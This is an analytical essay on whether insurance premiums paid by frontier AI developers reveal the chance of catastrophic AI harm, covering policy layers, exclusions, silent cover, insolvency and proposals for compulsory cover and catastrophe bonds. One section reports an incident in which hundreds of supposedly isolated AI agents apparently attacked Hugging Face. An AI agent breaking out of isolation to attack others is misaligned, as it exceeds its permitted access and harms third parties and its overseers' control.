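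If an insurer did sell a $300m policy for 10% of its limit, the usual upper bound on the annual chance of a loss that exhausts the policy would be 10%. Few people who worry about AI catastrophes think the annual chance of one is higher than that, so the bound would rule out very little.

### Self-insurance and captives

A developer can also set money aside for claims instead of buying more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle potential claims in the billions of dollars. A company that self-insures in this way pays any loss from its own assets. Nobody outside the company has to price the risk, so self-insurance provides no market evidence about its size.

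A more formal way to self-insure is through a captive, an insurance company that the business owns. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which holds the money and pays the parent's claims. Trout lists advantages including lower overheads, terms written for the parent's own needs and direct access to reinsurers. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyber attacks and social media liabilities, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements*. OpenAI had discussed setting one up, but said it didn't have one at the time.

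A captive's premium is a payment from one part of a corporate group to another. If the captive charges its parent too little and then suffers a large loss, the parent's shareholders bear the shortfall, just as they would have without the captive. For example, if a developer puts $500m into a captive and then has a $1.5bn loss, the captive pays $500m, the parent pays the other $1bn, and the group loses the full $1.5bn. Trout adds that captives have less reason than ordinary insurers to protect their credit ratings, because they don't need to attract outside customers. A parent that underestimates its own risk can therefore keep its captive's premiums low without much resistance.

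A captive can create a market price if it buys reinsurance for its highest layers. The reinsurer would be an outside company risking its own money, so its price would be as informative as the price of any other high layer. Companies rarely publish such prices, with some exceptions for other risks. Trout cites a 2020 report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had turned to catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover.

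Anthropic now has enough money to bear quite large losses. It had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The copyright settlement is about 1.1% of that total, and a full $500m tower would be less than 0.4%. Trout wrote in a December 2025 paper that a sudden $20bn liability could plausibly bankrupt the smaller AI companies, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. $20bn is now about 15% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

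Anthropic has already committed much of that money, though. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the same article, puts the company's cloud computing commitments at around $450bn over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. An incident that caused $20bn of harm might also drive away customers and investors just when Anthropic needed money to pay claims, so its ability to survive the loss would depend on more than its bank balance.

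For a company this rich, $300m or $500m of insurance does little to prevent bankruptcy, so it probably buys the cover for other reasons. Trout says general liability and cyber policies are practically required to sell to large businesses. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers are selling specialist policies to major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A developer that buys insurance for these reasons might choose a limit that satisfies its customers, whatever it thinks its worst loss could be.

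Investors put a price on some of the risk that Anthropic keeps. The company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt seems to trade at a yield of about 8.5%, according to thezvi. An uninsured loss large enough to bankrupt Anthropic would hurt the owners of that debt, so the yield should include some compensation for that risk. It also compensates them for the chance that revenue growth slows, that a competitor builds a better model, or that Anthropic can't pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.

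## Which AI harms would never become a claim on the top layer?

A developer's insurers expect to pay for only part of the harm its AI models might cause, and the price of its top layer reflects only that part. Harm to society includes every loss that anyone suffers. Liability is what the developer legally owes for that harm. Covered liability is the part its policies cover, and the payout is what insurers actually pay. Each amount is usually smaller than the one before, and any of the last three can be zero even when the harm is enormous.

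### From a $10bn harm to a payment

Suppose a developer with the invented tower has a 1% chance each year of causing $10bn of harm. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that the developer is liable for enough of the harm to exhaust the tower. If it is, there is a 40% chance that its policies cover the claim. The top layer's annual chance of a full loss from this cause is 1% × 30% × 40%, or 0.12%.

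The table splits the 30% and the 40% into separate filters. The table's percentages are also invented, and each applies only to cases that have passed the filters above it.

| Filter | Chance of passing | Annual chance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The $10bn harm happens | – | 1% |
| Someone can sue the developer | 60% | 0.6% |
| They prove causation and fault | 50% | 0.3% |
| The claim falls in the policy period | 80% | 0.24% |
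| No exclusion applies | 50% | 0.12% |
| The insurer can pay | 100% | 0.12% |

The expected harm is $100m a year, but the top layer's expected payment is $240,000, or 0.12% of its $200m limit. If every such harm led to a full payment, the expected payment would still be only $2m, because the limit is 2% of the harm. The filters then reduce that $2m by 88%.

Working back from 0.12% to the 1% annual chance of harm requires dividing by both percentages, which in practice are guesses. If the chance of liability is anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the chance of cover anywhere from 20% to 80%, the same 0.12% is consistent with an annual chance of harm between 0.25% and 6%. The upper bound from a premium weakens in the same way. The top layer's rate on line of 2.68% limits the chance of a covered loss above $500m, but if only 12% of $10bn harms lead to a covered loss, the annual chance of such harms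 could be as high as 22%.

The filters also depend on each other. Internal messages about a dangerous fault could help claimants prove negligence, but they could also help an insurer argue that the developer expected the harm, and liability policies commonly exclude expected harm. Multiplying separate probabilities of liability and cover would then overstate the chance of a payment.

### Who can sue, and what they must prove

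Business customers may have signed away most of their claim. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A customer that paid $2m and lost $500m because of a faulty model could recover at most $2m, which wouldn't use up the invented company's retention. The limit has an exception for intellectual property claims and doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, such as a bystander injured by a customer's robot.

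Claimants might also sue someone other than the AI developer. CSIS gives the example of *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over discrimination in hiring software, in which the defendant isn't the developer of the underlying AI model. Such a claim would fall on another company's tower, so the price of the developer's top layer would not reflect it.

Whoever the defendant is, claimants usually have to show what caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because full information about developers' risk management isn't public. Responsibility is also spread across model developers, application builders, the businesses that use the applications, and individual users. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, unless the law changes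 significantly, because it would be so hard to show which agent caused the harm.

A very large harm may not reach the top layer if several parties share liability for it. A developer held liable for 5% of a $10bn harm would owe $500m, which would exhaust the tower. At 3%, it would owe $300m, and the top layer would pay nothing.

Lawmakers can make claims easier to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, and its proposed but never adopted AI Liability Directive, as signs that legislators recognise how hard it is for victims to get evidence. Trout proposed in 2024 that developers should be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophic AI events, so that claimants wouldn't need to prove fault. If that raised the second filter in the table from 50% to 90%, the chance of a full loss would rise from 0.12% to about 0.22%.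 The top layer should then cost more, even though AI would be no more dangerous.

### Injuries that surface decades later

A harm can pass the first two filters and still fall outside this year's policy. Under a claims-made policy, if an injury happens in 2026 but leads to a lawsuit in 2056, the claim falls to the 2056 insurer, provided the developer still exists and can still buy cover. This year's price therefore includes nothing for it. By 2056, insurers may have anticipated such lawsuits and excluded them.

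An occurrence policy from 2026 would still cover claims made in 2056 for harm that occurred during its term, so its price should include late claims, discounted for the delay. At 4% interest, an insurer needs about $62m today to pay $200m in 30 years. A 0.12% chance of that payment adds 0.04 percentage points to the layer's rate on line, about a third of what it would add if the payment were due immediately.

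Underwriters would also have to anticipate the injury. Insurers that sold occurrence policies to asbestos companies in the mid-twentieth century were still paying claims decades later, on a scale they hadn't priced in. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, an article on Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers, says older occurrence policies could similarly cover AI lawsuits because they generally contain no AI exclusion. It adds that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies were broader.

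### Exclusions written for AI

An insurer can remove AI losses from a policy by attaching an exclusion. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which publishes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. The table compares them with a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
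|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
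| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, an American insurance agents' association. That definition would include the chatbots and coding agents that developers sell, but perhaps not a system that only sorts images or predicts equipment failures. Berkley's definition covers these too, because it extends to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

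The words "arising out of" can also make an exclusion very broad. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. For a company whose whole business is AI, CG 40 47 could exclude most of what its general liability policy is meant to cover.

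### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers that use state-regulated forms must file an exclusion before attaching it to policies. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Bloomberg Law gives 2,369 as the number filed, but Rosanes gives it as the number in force.

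These are counts of filings by state, so one insurer can account for dozens of them. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Its report also cites an April news story reporting that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests.

Even a filing in force only permits the insurer to use the exclusion. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, says several insurers have said publicly that they have no current plans to use what they filed, and that insurers often file broader wording than they intend to use straight away. AIG says it has no current plans to use its filing. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of the ISO forms so far as limited, although the chief executive of Testudo, which sells AI cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that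 he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The filings are an even weaker guide to the towers of frontier developers. They include umbrella and excess policies only where insurers file their forms with the states, and high layers often come from London, Bermuda or specialist American insurers outside that system. An outsider would need to read each policy in the developer's own tower. Follow-form wording usually applies the primary policy's exclusions to the layers above, but an excess insurer can add its own, so a top layer might exclude AI losses that the primary policy covers. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns of competing exclusions across a tower.

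It is also unclear how courts will treat these exclusions, because no leading case had tested them by July 2026. Policyholder Pulse, a blog that takes the side of policyholders, argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and may refuse to enforce one that removes most of the cover a company paid for. It says this argument is especially strong for technology companies. An insurer that isn't sure its exclusion will hold up in court has to keep some AI risk in its price. If the exclusion applied to every AI claim but courts refused to enforce it 30% of the time, the fourth filter in the table would be 30%, and the top layer would still have a 0.07% chance of a full loss.

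### War, nuclear and infrastructure exclusions

Some exclusions that have nothing to do with AI might matter more for the largest losses. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He doesn't quote any policy wording, so it isn't clear exactly which losses are excluded. But many of the worst scenarios people discuss seem likely to fall within at least one of these exclusions, such as a government using a stolen model in a cyber attack, a terrorist getting a model's help with a radiological weapon, or an AI agent shutting down a power grid.

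Exclusions of this kind also make the estimated tail too thin, because they remove a larger share of big losses than of small ones. If they apply to 10% of the losses in the invented tower's excess layer and 40% of those in its top layer, the loss on line falls from 1.62% to 1.46% in the excess layer and from 1.02% to 0.61% in the top layer. The midpoint method then gives a tail index of 1.9 instead of 1, which makes a $10bn loss about 1/300 as likely as a $500m loss, rather than 1/20. A flat loading has the opposite effect, making extreme losses look too likely, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

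### Silent cover

Aon estimates that most of the AI risk insurers bear is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it reverses the mismatch between price and cover, because the insurer bears a risk it never priced. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

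Suppose the insurer of the invented top layer has considered only ordinary losses, which give a loss on line of 1.02%. The $10bn AI harm adds 0.12 percentage points, so the true figure is 1.14%. An outsider who sees no AI exclusion in the policy might conclude that the insurer had judged the AI risk negligible, when it had not considered that risk.

Silent cover also undermines the upper bound that a premium normally puts on expected loss, because the insurer may not discover until claims arrive that it charged too little. If the annual chance of a covered AI loss that exhausts the tower were 5%, the top layer's loss on line would be about 6%, more than twice the 2.68% the insurer charges.

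An insurer might dispute such a claim, but Trout notes that courts tend to side with the policyholder when wording is ambiguous. According to National Law Review, insurers without an exclusion must either provide "unintended, unpriced coverage" or refuse to insure businesses that use AI.

Silent cover is probably a bigger problem in policies for ordinary businesses than in a developer's own tower, because an underwriter who quotes for OpenAI knows that it sells AI. But a developer's policy can still contain silent cover for particular AI harms. The underwriter could price only the kinds of lawsuit that developers already face, such as copyright claims, and overlook the chance that a model acting on its own causes physical damage.

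### When the insurer or the developer runs out of money

The last filter in the table rarely matters for a single $200m payment, but it does when one failure causes claims on thousands of policies. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable risks over a year with 99.5% confidence, according to Trout. An insurer can therefore obey the rules and still be unable to pay its claims after an event that happens once in 500 years. Its shareholders would lose only their investment, so they have little financial reason to make it charge for claims beyond what it could pay.

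Developers' ability to pay is similarly limited. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it owes more than it can pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that liability for harm is an ineffective way to regulate uninsurable risks, because such a company has nothing more to lose.

A judgment-proof company also has less reason to buy higher limits. Suppose the invented company, which can pay at most $2bn above its tower, considers buying another $1bn of cover excess of $500m. The new layer would save it $1bn on a $1.5bn loss. On a $10bn loss, the company would lose its $2bn with or without the layer, and the extra $1bn would go entirely to the people it harmed. The layer saves the company nothing on any loss above $3.5bn.

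If the invented curve continues above $500m, the new layer's expected payment is 4 × ln(1,500/500), or $4.4m a year. But the layer reduces the company's own expected cost by only $3.0m, because the rest of the benefit goes to victims whom the company couldn't have paid. A company that cared only about its own expected cost would refuse the layer at $4.4m, even though that price includes nothing for the insurer's expenses or capital. Outsiders would then have no price for losses between $500m and $1.5bn.

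Trout says studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for all the harm they cause. He was surprised to conclude that this isn't the main problem with frontier AI developers, and he thinks competition between them matters more. He finds it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay a $20bn liability. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents.

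He admits that his doubt about Altman and Musk is an intuition, and his conclusion about the four large companies depends on the size of the loss. He puts the net assets of each in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $1tn liability could make any of them judgment-proof. How much a layer's price reveals also depends less on whether a developer could survive a $20bn claim than on whether it has any reason to buy cover that high.

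### Harms that nobody can claim for

Some harms wouldn't lead to a claim no matter how rich the developer was. If an AI system costs 200 million people $50 each, the total harm is $10bn, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action can combine small claims, though, if the victims are identifiable and have similar losses from the same cause. If AI-generated propaganda makes people trust news and elections less, it is hard to say who has lost money or how much.

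According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), tort law emphasises physical harm over emotional harm. A user who became depressed after an AI companion isolated them from other people would have to show that the company "knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm" and behaved outrageously. A product could therefore harm millions of people in this way without producing many successful lawsuits.

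The most extreme disasters would prevent claims altogether. Weil describes harm as practically non-compensable if "no one is alive to sue or be sued" or the legal system has stopped working. If the invented company had a 0.1% annual chance of causing human extinction, that risk would add nothing to the expected payment on any layer, so a perfectly informed insurer would charge the same premium as if the chance were zero. An outsider couldn't correct for this by removing loadings or studying exclusions, because the price doesn't depend on that probability.

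These may also be the most important harms. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation wouldn't be feasible. People who think such catastrophes are extremely unlikely will disagree, and insurance prices can't settle the disagreement.

Weil proposes making developers pay for some of this risk in advance, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI agent causes $100m of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1tn catastrophe. A court could add $1bn, the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen. If the policy covered such awards, the price of the top layer would start to reflect harms that no court could compensate afterwards. But California, where many developers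 are based, doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages. LawAI, a legal research institute, also notes that the remedy works less well for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents.

### Severe accidents that insurance could pay for

Bloomberg Law accepts that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm "on a civilizational scale", but argues that most AI events could be severe without going that far. Its examples include an agent that makes unauthorised transactions, a cyber attack that spreads through a shared supplier, and a robotic system that injures workers. Each has identifiable victims who could sue soon afterwards, and courts and insurers would still be operating. If the policy covers such events and underwriters have considered them, the price of a high layer is useful evidence of how likely insurers think they are.

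Cover for physical injury and property damage from defective AI is still available under product and general liability policies. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, published a table based on Aon's work that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but this overstates the gap because nobody expects a cyber policy to pay for a physical injury or an employment policy to pay for a data breach. If insurers start widely using CG 40 47 and CG 35 08, which remove cover for physical injury and property damage from AI, prices will become less informative about those losses.

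The useful range depends on the type of loss as well as its size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those that insurers explicitly cover, those with silent cover, those they actively exclude, and those outside private insurance. It treats exclusion as a choice by the market, not proof that a risk is uninsurable. A $400m power failure could therefore fall outside the range because of an infrastructure exclusion, while a $5bn defect that injures customers could fall within it.

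Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. They describe larger "societal-scale risks", such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons, as all but uninsurable. Those limits concern what insurers could pay, while the estimated prices for developers' catastrophe cover stop at a few hundred million dollars.

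## Would comparisons, price changes or new instruments tell us more?

Even where a price exists, an outsider has to guess how much of it is loading, but comparing two prices can remove some of the guesswork. Suppose two developers buy the same layer, $200m excess of $300m, from the same insurers in the same month with the same wording. If the loading is the same percentage in both prices, it cancels, as it does between two layers of one tower, and the ratio of the prices equals the ratio of the expected losses.

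*Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering* (Boyer, 2012) compares companies by dividing each one's premium by its policy limit. It treats the premium as the frequency of lawsuits multiplied by their severity and by a loading factor, and uses the limit as a stand-in for severity. The division therefore leaves frequency multiplied by the loading. If the loading is the same for every company, taking logarithms turns it into a constant added to every company's figure, which doesn't affect the comparison.

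### When the loading cancels

In this invented example, the first developer's loss on line is the same as that of the invented tower's top layer, and the second developer's is twice as high.

| Loading | First developer | Second developer | Ratio (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02% | 2.04% | 2.00 |
| 50% of expected loss | 1.53% | 3.06% | 2.00 |
| 1% of limit | 2.02% | 3.04% | 1.50 |
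| Capital, uncertainty and expenses, as in the earlier premium example | 2.68% | 4.18% | 1.56 |
| Minimum price of 6% of limit | 6.00% | 6.00% | 1.00 |

The price ratio of 1.56 ranks the developers correctly but understates how much they differ. Subtracting one price from the other removes the flat charge for capital, but the proportional charges still inflate the difference. The prices differ by 1.50 percentage points, while the expected losses differ by 1.02. With a minimum price of 6%, the two developers look identical.

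Even a perfect ratio measures only relative risk. A ratio of 2 is consistent with loss probabilities of 0.01% and 0.02%, or of 1% and 2%. A regulator could use it to rank developers or to find out whether insurers reward a particular safety measure, but not to decide whether the risk is high. The ratio also leaves out any difference between the developers in losses above $500m, where both layers stop.

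Two real developers are unlikely to buy exactly the same cover, and a layer's notation doesn't show every difference. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that a claims-made policy may have a retroactive date, which removes cover for mistakes made before it. Insurers often choose the date when they first covered the company, but buyers can sometimes persuade them to move it back. If one developer's date is 2023 and the other's is 2026, the first policy covers three more years of past mistakes and should cost more, even if the developers are equally careful.

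A developer's size also affects its premium. A developer with twice as many users might have twice the expected loss even if each use of its models is just as safe. Dividing the premium by usage would correct for this only if the risk grows in proportion to use, and the risk of an accident during training may not. A developer that sells mainly in the United States may also pay more because lawsuits there tend to cost more.

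Bargaining power can distort the ratio in either direction. A true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.6 if the riskier developer negotiated a 20% discount, and as 2.5 if the safer developer did.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Looking at changes in one developer's price avoids some of these problems, because it compares the company with itself. The obvious recent test is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its agents probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July 2026. In August, the research organisation METR reported from its independent investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. An underwriter might see this as evidence that AI agents can fail together, which matters for very large losses.

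Public reports on OpenAI's cover give a disputed limit of $300m but no premium, so outsiders have no earlier price to compare with any price after July.

Even if we had prices from before and after the intrusion, the size of the change would depend on how confident the underwriter had been. Suppose the underwriter of the invented top layer puts the chance of a loss above $300m at 1.33% a year, with as much confidence as if that estimate came from one loss in 75 years. If the underwriter counts the intrusion as a thirtieth of such a loss, as Wood did with Three Mile Island and a $1bn accident, the estimate rises by only 3.3%. If the layer's expected loss rises in proportion, its premium goes up by about 2%. An underwriter with the same initial estimate but a tenth of the confidence would raise the estimate by 33% and the premium by about 19%.

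A premium can also jump without any change in expected loss. If the insurer responded to the intrusion by holding $30m of capital against the layer instead of $20m, the premium would rise by 22%. To an outsider, this would look much like the less confident underwriter's increase.

An incident might also make insurers price a risk they had overlooked. Trout reviews how insurers handled cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they price recognised risks fairly well, even with poor data, but that risks they hadn't considered have caused ruinous losses and sudden price rises. A sharp price increase after July could therefore mean that the old price left out this kind of accident and was poor evidence about it.

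Separating the intrusion's effect from market-wide price changes requires a comparison company. Suppose the rate on line for OpenAI's layer rose 50%, from 3% to 4.5%, while the rate for a similar layer at a technology company with little AI business rose 20%. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 leaves a 25% increase that the general market doesn't explain. Another AI developer would be a worse comparison because, if its agents were built in similar ways, its price would also reflect the intrusion, and the calculation would remove part of the effect being measured.

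General market conditions can easily affect insurance prices more than the underlying risk does. Intelligent Insurer's *IPO revival reshapes pressures and opportunities for D&O insurers, says Howden Re* describes rates for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance as falling while insurers' exposure grew. An outsider looking only at price would have thought the risk was shrinking.

Most policies also keep their price until renewal, which could be almost a year after an incident. By then the insurer may have narrowed the wording in response. If it excluded damage by autonomous agents, the price could even fall after an alarming accident.

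### Evidence from directors' and officers' insurance

Researchers can use D&O insurance to check whether differences in liability premiums reflect differences in risk. Most American companies keep the details of their cover private, but Canadian companies have to disclose them, so researchers including Core, Boyer, and Gillan and Panasian have used Canadian data.

Core (2000), in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, studied 110 Canadian companies with financial years ending between June 1993 and May 1994. He tested whether insurers charged more when shareholders had weaker control over managers, after allowing for factors such as size, profitability and previous lawsuits. A company whose governance was one standard deviation weaker than average paid about 32% more, partly because such companies also bought more cover. For the same amount of cover, Core's estimates imply a difference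 of about 23%.

Core found that companies whose premiums were high for their business risk also paid their chief executives more than he would have predicted. This suggests that underwriters had noticed something real about how the companies were run. Core didn't test the premiums against later lawsuits, so his finding doesn't necessarily mean that underwriters had estimated the chance of a lawsuit correctly. An American stock exchange listing or American operations also raised premiums, which supports the concern about comparing developers with different legal exposure.

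Boyer looked at 180 companies that first sold shares to the public in Canada between 1995 and 2005, and could calculate a rate on line for 103 of them. The average was about 0.72%, and the highest was almost 40 times the lowest. Companies with higher rates had lower share returns and more volatile share prices in their first year on the market. The rates didn't predict returns after that year. Boyer attributes these results to insurers having learned things from applications and interviews that investors found out only later.

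Boyer and Stern (2014), in *D&O insurance and IPO performance*, also find that higher prices for cover come before poor first-year returns and higher volatility. The two papers share an author and a research question, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent replication.

Share returns are also an indirect measure of liability risk. Shareholders are more likely to sue after a price fall, but Boyer notes that securities class actions were virtually unheard of in Canada before 2005. Premiums could also predict share price volatility even if insurers were bad at estimating lawsuits, because insurers may add a larger charge for uncertainty when a company is hard to predict.

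Boyer describes an American study that did look at lawsuits. Chalmers and colleagues (2002) examined 72 companies that had bought D&O insurance through the same broker before going public. Those with more cover were more likely to face lawsuits over the price of their shares. But a company chooses how much cover to buy, so this result may reflect its managers' knowledge rather than the insurer's.

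Underwriters do try to learn about individual companies. Baker and Griffith, as summarised by Boyer, interviewed 41 people in the D&O business and found that insurers assess a company's "culture", such as how strict its internal controls are, and the "character" of its leaders, including their attitude to risk. An underwriter could ask an AI developer similar questions. But D&O underwriters can also learn from past settlements, which in America averaged $33m in 2006 and 2007, while AI underwriters have hardly any claims from which to judge which answers matter.

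Core and Boyer both used each company's total premium rather than prices for separate excess layers, and the total depends mostly on the lower layers. In the Californian public district's tower, the top layer provides 40% of the cover but accounts for only 17% of the premium. A total premium could therefore be a good guide to ordinary lawsuits even if every insurer near the top had simply applied a customary ratio.

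Core's estimates indirectly indicate what higher cover costs. A company with twice the limit of an otherwise similar one paid only about 31% more. If expected losses rose with the limit at the same rate, the tail index would be about 0.61, which implies an infinite expected loss without a cap. However, a flat loading or falling customary ratios could affect this figure, and it comes from comparing companies with different limits, not from quotes for different layers. The D&O evidence therefore supports using premiums to rank companies on fairly common losses much more than to estimate a tail.

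### What each proposal would reveal

New rules or financial products could produce prices that don't exist today. The table compares the main proposals by how large a loss they would reach, who would pay if the risk were underestimated, and what besides the probability of loss would still affect the price.

| Proposal | Largest loss with a price | Who loses money if the price is too low | What remains in the price |
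|---|---|---|---|
| Published quotes at several attachment points | Top of the highest layer quoted | The insurer, if a developer buys the layer | Capital, expenses, uncertainty and any minimum price |
| Compulsory cover of about $2bn | About $2bn | The insurer that provides the cover | The same charges, with more capital for accumulation |
| Mutual insurer owned by developers | About $2bn, if it provides the compulsory cover | The developers, through the mutual | Expenses and reserves, less later refunds |
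| Joint pool of insurers | About $2bn, if it provides the compulsory cover | The insurers in the pool | Charges set without competing quotes |
| AI catastrophe bonds | Depends on the trigger | Bond investors | Charges for novelty, uncertainty and losses that coincide with falling AI shares |
| Government indemnity with fees set by survey | No fixed limit | Taxpayers | No market loading, but no market price either |

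### Published quotes

Publishing quotes would be the simplest change, but Canada's D&O rules show that disclosures can lack the necessary detail. Core had to leave out 26 companies because they disclosed no premium, or the premium for only part of their cover. Even complete disclosures usually gave only a total premium for the whole programme. A rule for AI developers would have to require the price, limit, attachment point, wording and date of each layer, along with any quotes the developer turned down.

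Quotes for layers above the existing tower would add the most information. Suppose the invented company obtained one for $200m excess of $500m. With the invented curve, this layer has an expected loss of $1.35m a year, or 0.67% of its limit. If an outsider could remove the loading from the quoted price, they could infer that S(500), the annual chance of a loss above $500m, is between 0.67% and 1.02%. The existing tower gives only the upper figure. But the new layer would give no lower limit for S(700), the annual chance of a loss above $700m.

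A regulator could get prices for larger losses without finding much more capital by asking for a thin layer high above the tower. A layer of $10m excess of $2bn puts only $10m at risk, and its expected loss on the invented curve is about $20,000 a year. An insurer with a minimum price of 1% of the limit would charge at least $100,000, five times the expected loss. The quote would apply to losses above $2bn, but it might show only the insurer's minimum price.

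Insurers would also need to honor their quotes. An insurer that knows nobody will buy the layer can quote a high price to discourage questions or a low one to please a customer, without losing money either way.

### Compulsory cover of $2bn

Trout's proposal would apply only to the few frontier developers and to specified catastrophic risks. Developers couldn't meet the insurance requirement through their own captive insurers. Insurers couldn't exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, failures of critical infrastructure, or systemic risks from widespread use of AI agents. The price would therefore reflect several harms that ordinary policies probably leave out, and an outsider could learn as much from that as from the higher limit.

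The four analysts from the earlier example agree about losses up to $500m and disagree about larger ones, so their estimates can show what the higher limit would add. Suppose the invented company extends its tower to $2bn with a layer of $1.5bn excess of $500m. The last column uses the same capital, uncertainty and expense charges as before.

| Losses beyond $500m | New layer's expected annual loss | Loss on line | Rate on line |
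|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 1.18% |
| Power law up to $10bn | $5.5m | 0.37% | 1.72% |
| Power law up to $1tn | $5.5m | 0.37% | 1.72% |
| Always $1tn | $12m | 0.80% | 2.35% |

The old tower gave all four analysts the same prices, whereas the new layer would separate the first and last from the other two. The two power laws would still give identical prices because they differ only above $10bn, even though their expected annual losses above the new $2bn limit are $6.4m and $24.9m. Raising the limit makes prices informative about larger losses, but not about losses above the new limit.

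Loadings could hide even the differences that remain. The table assumes that the insurer holds capital equal to a tenth of the limit. It might hold half the limit instead, because there are only a few developers to insure and their similar models might fail together. The three prices would then be about 5.9%, 6.4% and 7.1%. An outsider who misjudged the cost of capital by 10% could easily confuse one analyst's view with another's.

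### A mutual or a joint pool

Trout expects insurers to struggle to supply much more than $500m of cover, so he suggests two ways to provide the rest. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear power companies did. If they failed to cooperate, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that the ordinary market won't cover. He expects the mutual to be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members.

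A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could use information that outside insurers lack, because the developers could lend it engineers. But if five developers shared a $2bn loss equally, each would pay $400m, including the one that caused it. All five might prefer low premiums now and a small chance of a large bill later, so their total premiums would be a doubtful measure of risk. The way they divided that total could be more informative, because each developer would want the others to pay more and would therefore have a reason to point out their weaknesses.

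Refunds would make the price harder to interpret, as they did for the nuclear pools, because nobody would know the true cost of a year's cover until much later. A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" would go further by having frontier firms share damages that exceed the responsible firm's ability to pay. That would give developers a financial stake in one another's largest accidents, but it wouldn't by itself produce a yearly premium for outsiders to study.

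In a joint pool, outside insurers would bear the losses, so they would have more reason not to charge too little. Trout thinks that either kind of insurer would almost certainly have a monopoly. There would then be no rival quote to show whether a high price came from a high estimate of risk or a lack of competition. Insurers that had to join the pool also couldn't show disagreement by refusing to sell.

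A legal cap on liability could also limit what we learn from prices. In 2024 Trout proposed combining compulsory insurance with a cap on developers' liability, and he doubted that raising the cap much above $200bn would make developers more careful. No liability claim could exceed the cap, so no liability layer above it could have a meaningful price, however likely larger harms were.

### AI catastrophe bonds

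AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds that pay out after a defined AI disaster. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount, for an annual payment of 10% to 14%. That is five to seven times the expected loss, close to the multiples on Beazley's 2025 cyber bond. Because the 2% is an assumption, these figures aren't yet evidence of what investors believe.

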